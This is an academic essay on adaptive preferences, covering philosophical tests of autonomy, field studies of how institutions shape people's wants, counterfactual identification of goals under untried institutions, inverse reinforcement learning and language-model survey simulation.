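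Unlike the endorsement test, this test can handle the case of the starving woman, because her approval is no longer enough to make her preference autonomous. It also allows for degrees, since a preference is less autonomous when the injustice is graver or played a larger part in producing it.

Enoch thinks an injustice can cause a preference without making it suspect. He imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano and little else, where he comes to love playing, and he keeps it up after his release. An injustice caused his love of the piano, but he thinks the love is his own, because the injustice of the confinement was incidental to it. So a preference is suspect only if injustice shaped it "in the appropriate way", and he admits that he can't fully say what that way is. He also allows that people can later make such a preference their own, perhaps by understanding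 where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

If the ban violates the woman's rights and taught her not to want work, her preference is less than autonomous, even if she is proud of it. But Enoch thinks a preference may still be autonomous if something other than the injustice would have been enough to produce it. Perhaps the woman loves running a household and would have chosen it anywhere. Applying his test to her therefore also requires a counterfactual judgment about how her wants would have developed without the ban.

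Whether the man's preference is suspect depends largely on which preference it is. If nobody was to blame for the accident, his preference not to have the operation is not suspect. If a drunk driver hit him, an injustice put him in the wheelchair, but it would be odd to give his opinion of his own life less weight because the driver was drunk. Enoch could treat this case like the piano case. But if the man has also stopped wanting to travel because the city unjustly refuses to put ramps in its stations, that preference is suspect, while his preference about the operation is not. This seems the right way to distinguish them.

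Anyone who uses the test needs a theory of injustice. People who think the ban is just will say that it gives no reason to doubt the woman's preference. Enoch replies that we can usually rely on clear cases of injustice and don't need a complete theory. He also accepts that a demanding theory of justice would make most people's preferences less than fully autonomous, which he finds sad but not implausible. His position is reasonable as an account of autonomy, but anyone who hoped to judge institutions by what people want still faces the original circularity, because they must first judge the institutions to know which wants to trust.

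Enoch's test also doesn't cover all the deprivation that concerned Sen. A farmer whose poverty is nobody's fault may come to prefer having very little and be wholeheartedly content with that, even though he is just as underfed as he would be if a landlord had robbed him. Enoch thinks such a preference may be fully autonomous, though it may be bad in other ways.

### Who can say that a life is going badly?

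Philosophers usually invoke adaptive preferences to help people whose contentment hides a wrong. Elizabeth Barnes, in a 2009 article on disability and in *The Minority Body* (2016), argues that the idea can also be used against people. Many disabled people report that disability has not made their lives worse overall, and some say they would not want a cure. A common response is that they have adapted, so their testimony shows only how well people cope with misfortune.

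Barnes objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. Everyone adapts to the body they have, so adaptation alone can't discredit anyone's testimony. To call the man's contentment a suspect adaptation, a critic must already think that life in a wheelchair is a bad thing to be content with. The critic can't assume this, because it is the question in dispute and the man's testimony is evidence about it. Barnes thinks the same reasoning would allow people to dismiss the testimony of other minorities. In a society that despises homosexuality, for example, someone could dismiss gay people's satisfaction with their lives by saying that they had just adapted to a bad situation.

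This argument seems right against anyone who relies on adaptation alone, but it may protect too many preferences from distrust. If we should believe the man when he says he is content, perhaps we should believe the woman too. One difference is that he walked for thirty years, so he knows both lives, whereas she has lived only under the ban. This is a good reason to give his testimony more weight, but it doesn't support the testimony of someone who has been unable to walk since birth. Another difference is that other people impose the ban on her, and some of them benefit when she accepts it. Whether that difference matters depends on a judgment about justice, as Enoch's test does.

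Critics have made a related complaint on behalf of women in poor countries, saying that theorists who call these women's preferences adaptive portray the women as dupes who cannot form their own values, and so encourage outsiders to take over their decisions. Khader replied in a 2012 article that the idea does not have to imply this. On her definition, a woman's preference is adaptive if it is bad for her and she would probably change it in better conditions. A woman with such a preference may have thought about it very carefully and got the best terms available to her.

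In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) makes a similar complaint about some fellow feminists, who hold that living in decent social conditions is part of being autonomous. One of the main uses of the concept of autonomy is to limit paternalism. If people can't be autonomous under oppression, this limit doesn't protect the people officials are most likely to push around. Khader adds that oppressed people who seem to misunderstand their own interests are often judging correctly how a change would affect them. Her example, from the philosopher Uma Narayan, is of veiled women who depend on the income from a shrine that people visit partly because of the women's visible purity. A reformer who closed the shrine to free them from the veil would also take away their income.

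Enoch's theory differs somewhat from those Khader criticizes, because it concerns a preference's history rather than the person's present conditions, but it raises the same worry. Enoch responds by separating two values. One is living by commitments that are really one's own, which injustice can damage. The other, sovereignty, is having the final say over one's own life, and a woman keeps her claim to that even if her preference is adaptive. Refusing to let her act on the preference may itself violate her sovereignty. This distinction works in a philosophy article, but an official who has just learned that a woman's preferences are "non-autonomous" may not remember it.

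### Is adaptation the problem at all?

Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner doesn't defend all of them. He thinks whether a preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it, so his test resembles the endorsement test. It works very well for the man in the wheelchair, but it seems to have the same difficulty as the endorsement test with a woman who thoroughly approves of starving herself.

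Enoch agrees that adapting is often an excellent idea, and that under oppression it may be a way to survive, but he still finds something irrational in it. If someone offers you a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the teenager who comes to prefer philosophy to music because it hurts to go on wanting music has a reason to have that preference, but no new reason to think philosophy is the better career. Enoch calls hers a reason of the wrong kind. He adds that this doesn't settle whether she is to blame, whether she would be better off without the preference, or whether it is her own. The man may have changed his mind about the operation for the same kind of reason, so this flaw won't distinguish his case from the woman's.

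Dorsey (2018) argues more radically, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. Two cases help to show why his claim is plausible. The teenager's preference is adaptive, and nobody minds. A rich woman with every option open to her, on the other hand, might read a foolish book about wifely duty and begin to starve herself. She hasn't adapted to any lack of options, but her friends have every reason to be alarmed. So adaptation is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a preference troubling.

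The tests tend to support Dorsey's view, because each identifies a fault that a preference can have without being adaptive. The cinema audience was covertly influenced, but it had not adapted to a lack of ice cream, which was on sale in the foyer. People can also have ordinary cravings they don't endorse, want things that ruin their health when better things are available, or acquire beliefs from unjust propaganda.

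*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences involve an error, in which a person changes what the reasons behind her preference mean. The fox, for example, might always have refused sour grapes, and might now stretch "sour" to cover grapes he would once have called sweet. A woman who has always wanted to be useful might gradually come to mean useful at home. Neither would notice a change of mind, because the words stay the same. This could well explain some cases, but Dorsey could still say that the error is what is wrong with them and that the adaptation only prompted it.

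Someone who thinks that welfare consists in getting what one wants also has to explain why a preference's history should matter. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, holds that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference is authentic, and that a preference is authentic if it has no covert explanation. Enoch doubts that a preference-based view can easily make room for such conditions. If a preference is like an itch, it gives you a reason to satisfy it wherever it came from. If it is more like a judgment about what is worth having, its origins may matter a great deal, but then it is unclear why we shouldn't ask directly what is worth having.

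Procedural tests require the fewest assumptions about what is good, but they miss people whose wants fit a bad situation perfectly. Nussbaum, Khader and Enoch can explain what is wrong in many of those cases, but only because they rely on a view of flourishing or justice that doesn't come from the preferences being judged. That doesn't make their views wrong, since most of us are more certain that starvation is bad than we are of any theory of welfare. In less clear cases, though, people who disagree about what is good or just will also disagree about whose preferences to distrust.

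Dorsey's argument is about whether a preference is a good guide to what we should value or do for someone. It has much less force when the question is what that person would want in other circumstances, and there a harmless adaptation can mislead as badly as a harmful one. The teenager's love of philosophy may be entirely sensible and still be poor evidence of what she would choose if she had been born with a gift for music. The woman's "no" might pass every test and still change within a year of the ban's ending, and a preference that fails every test might last the rest of her life.

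## How much do existing institutions shape what people want?

Researchers can't observe what the woman would have wanted without the ban. But institutions sometimes change for some people and not for others much like them, and researchers can then compare what the two groups want. They have done this with Indian village councils, Argentine land titles and the division of Germany. They have also compared how people bargain in societies with very different economies.

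The results leave little doubt that institutions affect the answers people give, but a changed answer can mean several things, as can the answers in Sen's health surveys. Suppose the ban ends, and ten years later many more women say they want jobs. Their goals may have changed. They may have wanted the independence that a job brings all along, and only now believe they could have it. Or their goals and beliefs may be the same, and they are no longer afraid to talk about them.

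### How an institution might change a taste

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how well an institution satisfies them. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that this approach fails if the institution also changes those preferences, because predicting a policy's results or judging them coherently then requires accounting for the change. He drew on psychology, anthropology, history and experimental economics to describe five ways markets and other economic institutions might shape what people want.

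An institution can affect how people understand a choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the split, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the other player has no say. Elizabeth Hoffman and her collaborators made both games more like a market by having proposers win their role in a trivia quiz and by calling the game an "exchange" instead of a division of ten dollars. Proposers then offered significantly less. Bowles thinks such experiments bring out selfish behaviour that people were already capable of, rather than making them selfish.

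Payment can change why people do something. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, William Upton offered money to only some of them. People who had often given blood before were substantially less likely to give if he offered them money.

Institutions also affect which habits benefit people. A reputation for generosity is much more useful in a village where the same people deal with each other for decades than in a market of strangers who meet once. Daily work may also shape people's attitudes, even ones that seem unrelated to it. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and reported that less than four hours of work on them changed people's views on a wide range of subjects, including the individual and society.

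Finally, institutions affect whom people learn from and copy. Bowles has a simple model of this, in which everyone has one of two traits, x or y, and children acquire their traits partly by copying whatever is common and partly by copying whatever pays. Let p be the share of people with trait x, and let B(x) and B(y) be the average payoffs to the two traits. The weight on conformity is α, the strength of the pull towards the commoner trait is σ, and k is the share at which this pull favours neither trait. The shares stop changing when

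ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = B(y) − B(x).

The left side is the advantage x gets from being common, and the right side is how much higher y's payoff is. Suppose x is wanting to keep house and y is wanting paid work, with α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5. Then 80 per cent of women could go on wanting to keep house even though women who want paid work do better by 0.3. For this to be stable, the advantage of y has to grow quickly enough as x spreads. So most people wanting something is weak evidence that wanting it serves them well. If each round of copying takes a generation, lifting the ban might change women's payoffs at once but their wants only slowly.

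Bowles admits that few of these effects have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. He suggests distinguishing a change in preferences from a change in incentives by checking whether the behaviour outlasts the institution. If a shopkeeper gives honest weight only while inspectors visit, the inspections changed her incentives. If she still gives honest weight after moving to a town with no inspectors, they may have changed her preferences. But Bowles uses "preferences" for almost any lasting reason for behaviour, including habits and moral commitments, so even a shopkeeper who stays honest without inspectors may not have acquired a new goal.

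### Women at the head of village councils

A 1993 Indian law reserved the leadership of some village councils for women and selected the villages at random. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this random selection to study what parents in West Bengal wanted for their children and what the children wanted for themselves. They had 8,453 surveys of parents and of adolescents aged 11 to 15, from 495 villages. Both generations had higher ambitions for boys than for girls. In villages where the post had been reserved for two election cycles, this gap was 32 per cent smaller among adolescents than in villages that had never had a reservation, and 20 or 25 per cent smaller among parents, depending on the version of the paper.

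These are percentages of a gap, so most of the gap remained. If 60% of parents wanted a son to go to university and 20% wanted it for a daughter, closing a quarter of the gap would reduce it from 40 percentage points to 30. Behaviour changed more. The gap in schooling disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores.

Because the law chose villages at random to have women leaders, the effect is unlikely to come from ambitious villages choosing them. It is less clear why the leaders had this effect. Beaman and colleagues found no evidence that young women's job opportunities had improved, so they think the leaders mainly served as role models. But a council led by a woman may also govern differently. *Lab-in-the-field experiments*, a review of research on gender, cites several studies in which women leaders made different policy decisions from men, including on spending for vulnerable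 people. If a council dug a well near the houses, for example, girls might stay in school because they no longer had to fetch water, whether or not they admired the council's leader.

The schooling results make it unlikely that families had merely learned what to tell an interviewer, but they don't show whether girls acquired new goals or new beliefs. A girl who sees a woman run the council learns that a woman can do so, and she may start to mention an ambition she had thought too silly to count. Or public life may never have appealed to her until she saw someone live it. To distinguish between these explanations, an interviewer could ask girls in both kinds of village what they would choose if every career were equally open to them. If their answers no longer differed between the villages, new beliefs would be the more likely explanation.

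Television seems to have had a similar effect without any change in who governed. According to *Policies and interventions to remove gender‐related barriers to girls' school participation*, a systematic review, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003 as cable television reached their villages. After it arrived, attitudes became more egalitarian and fewer girls dropped out of school, while boys' dropout rates did not change significantly. Jensen and Oster found some evidence that the cause was exposure to life outside the village. This is consistent with television changing beliefs about what is possible, but programmes can also make a way of life look attractive. The order in which villages got cable was also not random.

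### Squatters with and without land titles

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought the state owned it, but it belonged to several private owners. The provincial government passed a law to expropriate the land and give it to the squatters. Some owners accepted the compensation, and the families on their land got titles. Other owners went to court, and twenty years later most of the families on their land still had no titles. Since the families could not have known whose land they were settling on, which of them got titles was close to random.

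Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, compared the two groups and found that squatters with titles scored 20 per cent higher on an index of "market" beliefs. An earlier version, *Property Rights and Beliefs* (2004), reports the answers to each question from 313 households interviewed in 2003:

| Answer | Without title | With title | Buenos Aires generally |
|---|---|---|---|
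| A person can succeed without a large group's support | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% | 48% |

The difference on hard work could easily be chance, and the evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on the first two questions. Di Tella and colleagues' interviewers did not know which families had titles or what the study was about. Some families had missed out on a title because they had moved or not completed the paperwork, so the researchers used the offer of a title in their estimates to keep these families from distorting the result. Families who left the settlement before 2003 were not interviewed, however, and this could still distort the result if having a title affected who left.

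The two groups also differed in more than whether they held land titles. 3ie's *Property Rights for the Poor*, a plan to replicate a related study of the same titles, notes that the study found effects on housing investment, household structure and education, but none on labour income or access to credit. The differences in belief remained when Di Tella and colleagues adjusted for schooling, income and house size.

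They also asked about values, meaning views on how things ought to be. One question described two bricklayers, one more efficient and the other with a larger family to support, and asked whether it was fair to pay the efficient one more. Titles made no detectable difference to the answers, but the estimate for this question has a margin of error of about 12.5 percentage points either way, so the survey could have missed an effect as large as the 12-point difference on whether people can succeed alone. The result is therefore only weak support for the authors' interpretation that the titles changed people's beliefs but not their values.

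Opinions about fair pay are not goals either. The question closest to a goal is whether money is important for happiness, which Di Tella and colleagues classify as a belief. Someone who says that money isn't important may be describing how the world works, or telling the interviewer that she doesn't much want money. Di Tella and colleagues favour the explanation that people adopt convenient beliefs, and that families without titles feel their bad luck less if they play down material things. If so, the squatters resemble Elster's fox. But the families may instead be right about their own situations. A family still waiting for a title may well need its neighbours' support, while a family with a title can improve its house alone. Di Tella and colleagues doubt this because the two groups live side by side and have much the same information, but people often learn more from their own lives than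 from their neighbours'.

*The Deregularization of Land Titles* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2016) later documented families in the same area whose ownership had become informal again. Asking them the same questions again would be a good test of whether people lose the beliefs when they lose their titles. Elster treated such a reversal as a sign of adaptation.

### Bargaining in fifteen societies

Titles made the squatters' beliefs more favourable to markets, but this does not show whether living with markets makes people more selfish. Bowles suspected that fewer people would have "nice traits", habits that benefit those they deal with, in idealised markets where strangers meet briefly and move on. Consistent with this, the laboratory results in *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter 2005) showed that people cared less about others in more anonymous settings and that market competition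 made them more opportunistic.

The pattern looks different outside the laboratory. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team that included Bowles ran ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results as *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People tended to offer more in societies where they traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family to make a living. These two features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between societies in the 2001 article, and about half in a fuller 2005 analysis.

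These findings may be compatible with the laboratory results, since an afternoon of competition can bring out selfishness in people who have spent their lives learning to trade fairly with strangers. Bowles also points out that trust makes trade easier wherever contracts are incomplete or hard to enforce, as most real ones are. An earlier comparison of four countries gives reason to doubt any simple theory that markets make people more selfish or less. Alvin Roth and his colleagues found higher offers in the United States and Yugoslavia than in Israel and Japan, although Bowles describes the United States as apparently the most market-like of the four and Yugoslavia as the least.

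The fifteen societies differ in many ways besides their markets, and nobody assigned markets to them at random. Fair-minded societies might take up trade more readily, in which case their values would explain their markets. Fifteen averages are also very little data for estimating the effects of two features. Differences between individuals in the same society, such as how much each person traded, did not reliably predict their offers, so the cause may be a norm the whole group shares.

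An offer involves real money, so there is less reason to suspect that people are saying what the researcher wants to hear, though a player may still want to look generous in front of a visitor. The harder problem is that an offer depends on beliefs as well as goals. A completely selfish proposer will offer half if she expects her partner to reject anything less. People may also have understood the game differently. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people turned down offers of more than half. The researchers connected this to local customs in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation. Someone who refuses 60 per cent for that reason may want money as much as anyone else does, but not enough to take on the obligation they think comes with it.

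### Germany after the Wall

None of these studies clearly passes Bowles's test, because the people in them were mostly still living under the institutions in question. German reunification comes much closer, because from 1990 people who had lived under Communism and people who had lived under capitalism had the same laws and national government.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, used a large household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security, for example when they are old, ill or out of work. East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did. The opposite was also possible, since people might have reacted to 45 years of dictatorship by turning strongly against it (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, quoted in Econlib 2005). The 2005 working paper, *Good bye Lenin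 (or not?)*, reports that the difference remained after adjusting for economic incentives, which matters because poorer people have more to gain from redistribution. The difference was especially large among older people, who had spent longer under Communism, and it was shrinking at a rate that would close it in one to two generations.

The follow-up *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) still found a difference 27 years after reunification, though convergence had slowed significantly. It also found evidence that parents were passing their preferences on to children born after reunification. This is roughly what one would expect from Bowles's model, in which a trait can persist for a long time because people grow up among others who have it.

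The comparison depends on East and West Germans having been alike before the country was divided, but *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that they already differed. Many social and economic statistics from before the Second World War differ along the later border. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they were not a random sample of East Germans.

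Flight alone could produce a sizeable difference. Suppose 50 of 100 East Germans favour a large role for the state, and 20 of the other 50 leave. Support rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent (50 of the remaining 80), although nobody has changed their mind. The real refugees were surely more mixed, but the example shows how researchers could mistake the effect of departures for a change in people's views. Flight might also help explain why the difference was larger among older people, since they included those who had been adults before 1961 and had decided to stay.

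Becker and colleagues recommend a more cautious reading of this research, and they are right to be cautious about the size of the effect, but it is less clear that their evidence explains the convergence. If East Germans had always wanted more from the state for reasons that went back to before the war, it is not obvious why the difference would start shrinking once the two sides shared a government. Migration after 1990 and rising incomes in the East could each account for some of the shrinking. Still, the convergence suggests that institutions had some effect, though the difference between East and West at any one time is a poor measure of how much.

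Fear of speaking probably explains little, because by 1997 East Germans could criticise or praise the old system without risking prison. It is harder to tell whether East and West Germans had different goals or different beliefs about how to achieve them. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions indoctrination in schools as one possible cause, which could have changed either. An East German and a West German may both want a secure old age, but the East German may trust a state pension more because she has seen one work and never had a private one. The survey would then record their different beliefs about what private provision can do as different preferences about the state.

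### Compared with whom?

Institutions influenced people's preferences on both sides of each comparison. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln write about the effect of Communism on people's preferences, but West Germans also grew up with schools, employers and a government that influenced what they expected from the state. If 70 per cent of East Germans and 50 per cent of West Germans wanted the state to provide, the 20-point difference could be the effect of Communism, capitalism or both. In the villages, institutions had likewise influenced what parents wanted for their daughters, whether women led the council or men always had.

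Institutions have shaped everyone, so even a larger survey would not find a group of people free of their influence. Bowles opens his review with a passage in which Thomas Hobbes asks readers to imagine men who have just sprung out of the earth "like mushrooms", fully grown and with no ties to one another. But real children need someone to feed them and teach them to talk, and whoever does so is already part of some kind of family arrangement.

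## Can we work out what people would want under institutions nobody has lived under?

The field studies compared people under institutions that already existed somewhere. Suppose instead that a country is considering replacing its ban on women's work with arrangements that no society has tried. Researchers can interview only women who live under the ban, and they have to estimate from those interviews how many women would want paid work under the new arrangements.

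Let k be a set of institutions, with k₀ for the present ones and k* for the proposed ones, and let Gᵢ(k) be the goal that person i would have under k. Each woman has a goal for every possible k, but researchers see only her goal under k₀. A survey can therefore estimate the distribution of G(k₀), but the country wants to know the distribution of G(k*) among the same women. How to choose k* is a separate problem, so suppose that parliament has already chosen it.

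G(k*) is defined by an intervention on k, which means changing these women's institutions while leaving alone everything that institutions don't affect, such as the climate. Finding women who already live under other institutions is not enough. Suppose some women have emigrated to places where they can work, and 80 per cent of them want jobs. Many probably left because they wanted jobs, so we can learn little from the figure about how the same freedom would affect the women who stayed.

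We also have to specify when the intervention starts. A woman of forty may want a job if the ban is lifted tomorrow but not if she grew up without it, or the reverse. The second case becomes hard to define over several generations, because new institutions would change who marries whom and therefore which children are born.

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would fix a single answer. With a thousand interviews, the margin of error on a figure of 30 per cent is about 3 percentage points, and with a million it is about 0.1. But both margins are for G(k₀), and the extra interviews add no observations of G(k*). The interviewers could ask each woman what she thinks she would want if the ban ended. Her forecast might be quite good, but she formed it under the ban, and nobody can check it while the ban lasts.

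### Four types of women

Suppose 30 per cent of women want paid work under k₀. We can sort women into four types by whether they want it under k₀ and whether they would want it under k*. The table shows how common each type is in three imaginary countries.

| Type | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants paid work | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Wants it only under k₀ | 0% | 30% | 0% |
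| Wants it only under k* | 70% | 0% | 25% |
| Never wants it | 0% | 70% | 45% |
| **Share wanting it under k₀** | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Share wanting it under k*** | **100%** | **0%** | **55%** |

A perfect survey under k₀ would give the same result in all three countries. It would show that the first two types add up to 30 per cent and the other two to 70 per cent. The share under k* is the sum of "always" and "only under k*", which is one type from each pair. The survey doesn't show how either pair divides, so the share under k* could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

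Hardly anyone would believe that a real country was like A or B, but the reasons for doubting it come from outside the survey, such as what women want in other countries.

Now assume that every woman who wants a job under the ban (k₀) would still want one without it (k*). Then no women are of the type "only under k₀", exactly 30 per cent are of the type "always", and the share who would want a job under k* lies between 30 and 100 per cent. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey, describes the bounds that Charles Manski derived from it.

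The assumption could be false. A woman might want a job under the ban because wages would let her leave her father's house. If k* gives every adult an income, she could leave without a job and might then find that the work never interested her. The survey would count her among the 30 per cent whether she wanted the work itself or only a way to leave. Anyone who assumes there are no such women is making a causal judgement that did not come from the survey.

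More assumptions narrow the range further. If at most half of the women who don't now want a job would want one under k*, the share of women who would want a job under k* is between 30 and 65 per cent. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. This helps here because a reader who finds "at most half" arbitrary can go back to the wider range without rejecting the whole analysis.

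### Borrowing an answer from another society

Suppose researchers find a second society that has lived under k* for a long time, where 55 per cent of women want paid work. This figure applies to the first society only if the same share of women there would want paid work under k*. The share could be different if the two societies differ in anything else that affects what people want, such as religion or wealth. The figure could also mislead if women who wanted jobs had moved to the second society, or if "wanting a job" means something different there.

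Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured between two societies. Suppose that in the second society 65 per cent of women in towns and 25 per cent of women in the countryside want paid work, and that three-quarters of women live in towns. Overall, 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 25 = 55 per cent of women there want paid work. If only a quarter of women in the first society live in towns, the adjusted estimate for that society is 0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 25 = 35 per cent. The adjustment assumes that women in towns would respond to k* in the same way in both societies, and that women in the countryside would too. Researchers can't test this with data from the first society, because nobody there has lived under k*. The assumption can fail even for two halves of one nation, since East and West Germany already differed before the country was divided.

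The two societies also have different histories, since only the second society's women grew up with mothers who had lived under k*. If daughters copy their mothers, 55 per cent might be a reasonable forecast for the first society in sixty years but a bad one for next year.

If nobody has lived under k*, the second society offers only a partial comparison. It may have opened half of all occupations to women, for example, while k* would open all of them. If opening occupations never lowers the share and the societies don't differ in any other way, the share under k* is at least 55 per cent. A researcher who assumes that the share rises in a straight line, from 30 per cent in the first society to 55 in the second, would estimate 80 per cent under k*. But perhaps the first half of the occupations included all the jobs that women wanted, in which case the share would stay at 55. The researcher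 can't tell from two societies which estimate is right. Data from a third or fourth would help, but the researcher would still be extrapolating beyond all of them.

### Can behaviour reveal goals?

So far the example has assumed that a survey can record what women want. Researchers in artificial intelligence have instead tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour, using methods called inverse reinforcement learning. These methods look for a reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how well it serves the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't identify this function if the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

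They write R for the reward function and π for the person's policy, meaning what she does in each situation. A planner p turns her goals into actions and contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the goals are.

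Suppose the ban has ended and a woman refuses a job. At least three odd explanations fit her refusal exactly:

1. She has no goals, so refusing and accepting both score 0. Her planner refuses regardless of the scores.
2. She wants to refuse, so refusing scores 1 and accepting scores 0. Her planner picks the action with the highest score.
3. She wants to accept, so refusing scores −1 and accepting scores 0. Her planner picks the action with the lowest score.

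A neighbour would give a more ordinary explanation, perhaps that she would like the money but is afraid of a quarrel with her mother-in-law, which also fits her behaviour. Watching her refuse more jobs won't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, which is far more than any survey could provide. If that policy covers k*, the observer knows what she would do under k*, but still not what she would want.

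The second and third explanations have opposite consequences for anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result to show that if an AI system can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, would not exclude the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the woman's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each odd explanation consists of such a description and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

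The ordinary explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and biases would contain many such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary explanation is more complex, and their support for this is mostly qualitative.

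Simplicity alone can't identify a person's goals, even if the conjecture is false. For any pair (p, R) of a planner and its goals, the pair (−p, −R) reverses both the goals and the way the planner uses them, and produces the same behaviour. It takes only slightly more code to write. So even if the ordinary explanation were among the simplest, one with the opposite goals would be about as simple.

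One weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair can be written as a single character, but she would have to know the correct pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, which seems fair. They also find that measures that count a program's running time don't solve the problem.

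### Assumptions that restore an answer

People guess one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. An observer who makes such assumptions can reach a conclusion about what someone wants.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose an action more often when it serves their goals better. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the woman accepts two out of ten similar job offers, accepting must be worth about 1.4 units less to her than refusing (ln(0.8/0.2)). The size of the unit depends on how noisy her choices are. The method gives a definite answer only because it assumes her mistakes are random. If she refuses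 jobs out of ingrained shame that she would like to be rid of, the method counts the shame as part of what she wants.

*Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, proposes to count something as a bias only if the person herself regards it as one. An observer would then set aside the woman's shame if she disowns it. The post's examples show how many preferences this could affect. People generally take on the preferences of their social group, and an addict may say he wants to continue and act accordingly, though he would have said and done the opposite if he had never started. The proposal has the same problem as other tests of endorsement, since a woman who grew up under the ban may be proud of her shame and so not regard it as a bias.

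Shared assumptions about mistakes also vary with culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If k* changed people's ideas of what is reasonable, an observer from k₀ and an observer from k* might watch the same woman refuse a job and disagree about what she wanted, though both explanations could fit her behaviour perfectly.

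Another approach is to examine how the person's mind produces their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is behaving as if he has a stronger one, and she stays in. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging her chances by his confidence. Both explanations fit her move. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it stays in when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. The theorem therefore leaves room for evidence other than behaviour. But neurons aren't labelled, and even in a program, the person reading the code has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

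### Asking a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can describe a person to it and ask it to answer a survey as that person would, a method sometimes called silicon sampling. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses the economist John Horton's proposal to use such models as laboratories for counterfactual worlds that would be hard to create with human subjects. The proposal has some appeal here because the training text comes from many countries and centuries, so a model may have picked up regularities about how institutions affect people that no single survey would reveal. The paper accepts that a model might have learned some representation of "what it is to be human" that keeps its behaviour human-like in new environments, but warns that its behaviour in old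 tasks need not constrain its behaviour in new ones.

The most careful recent test concerns new questions under existing institutions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area by giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 questions before 1,161 residents answered them, so it could not have memorised the results. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). Two simple statistical methods scored only about 0.2.

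The detailed results are discouraging for predicting a distribution of goals, though. The simulated answers had a detectably different distribution from the real ones on 20 of the 22 questions, usually because they bunched on one or two options. One of the largest errors was on the question of where people would prefer to live in three years, which is closer to a question about goals than most of the others. Bafna and colleagues recommend the method for choosing survey questions, but say that the actual figures must still come from people.

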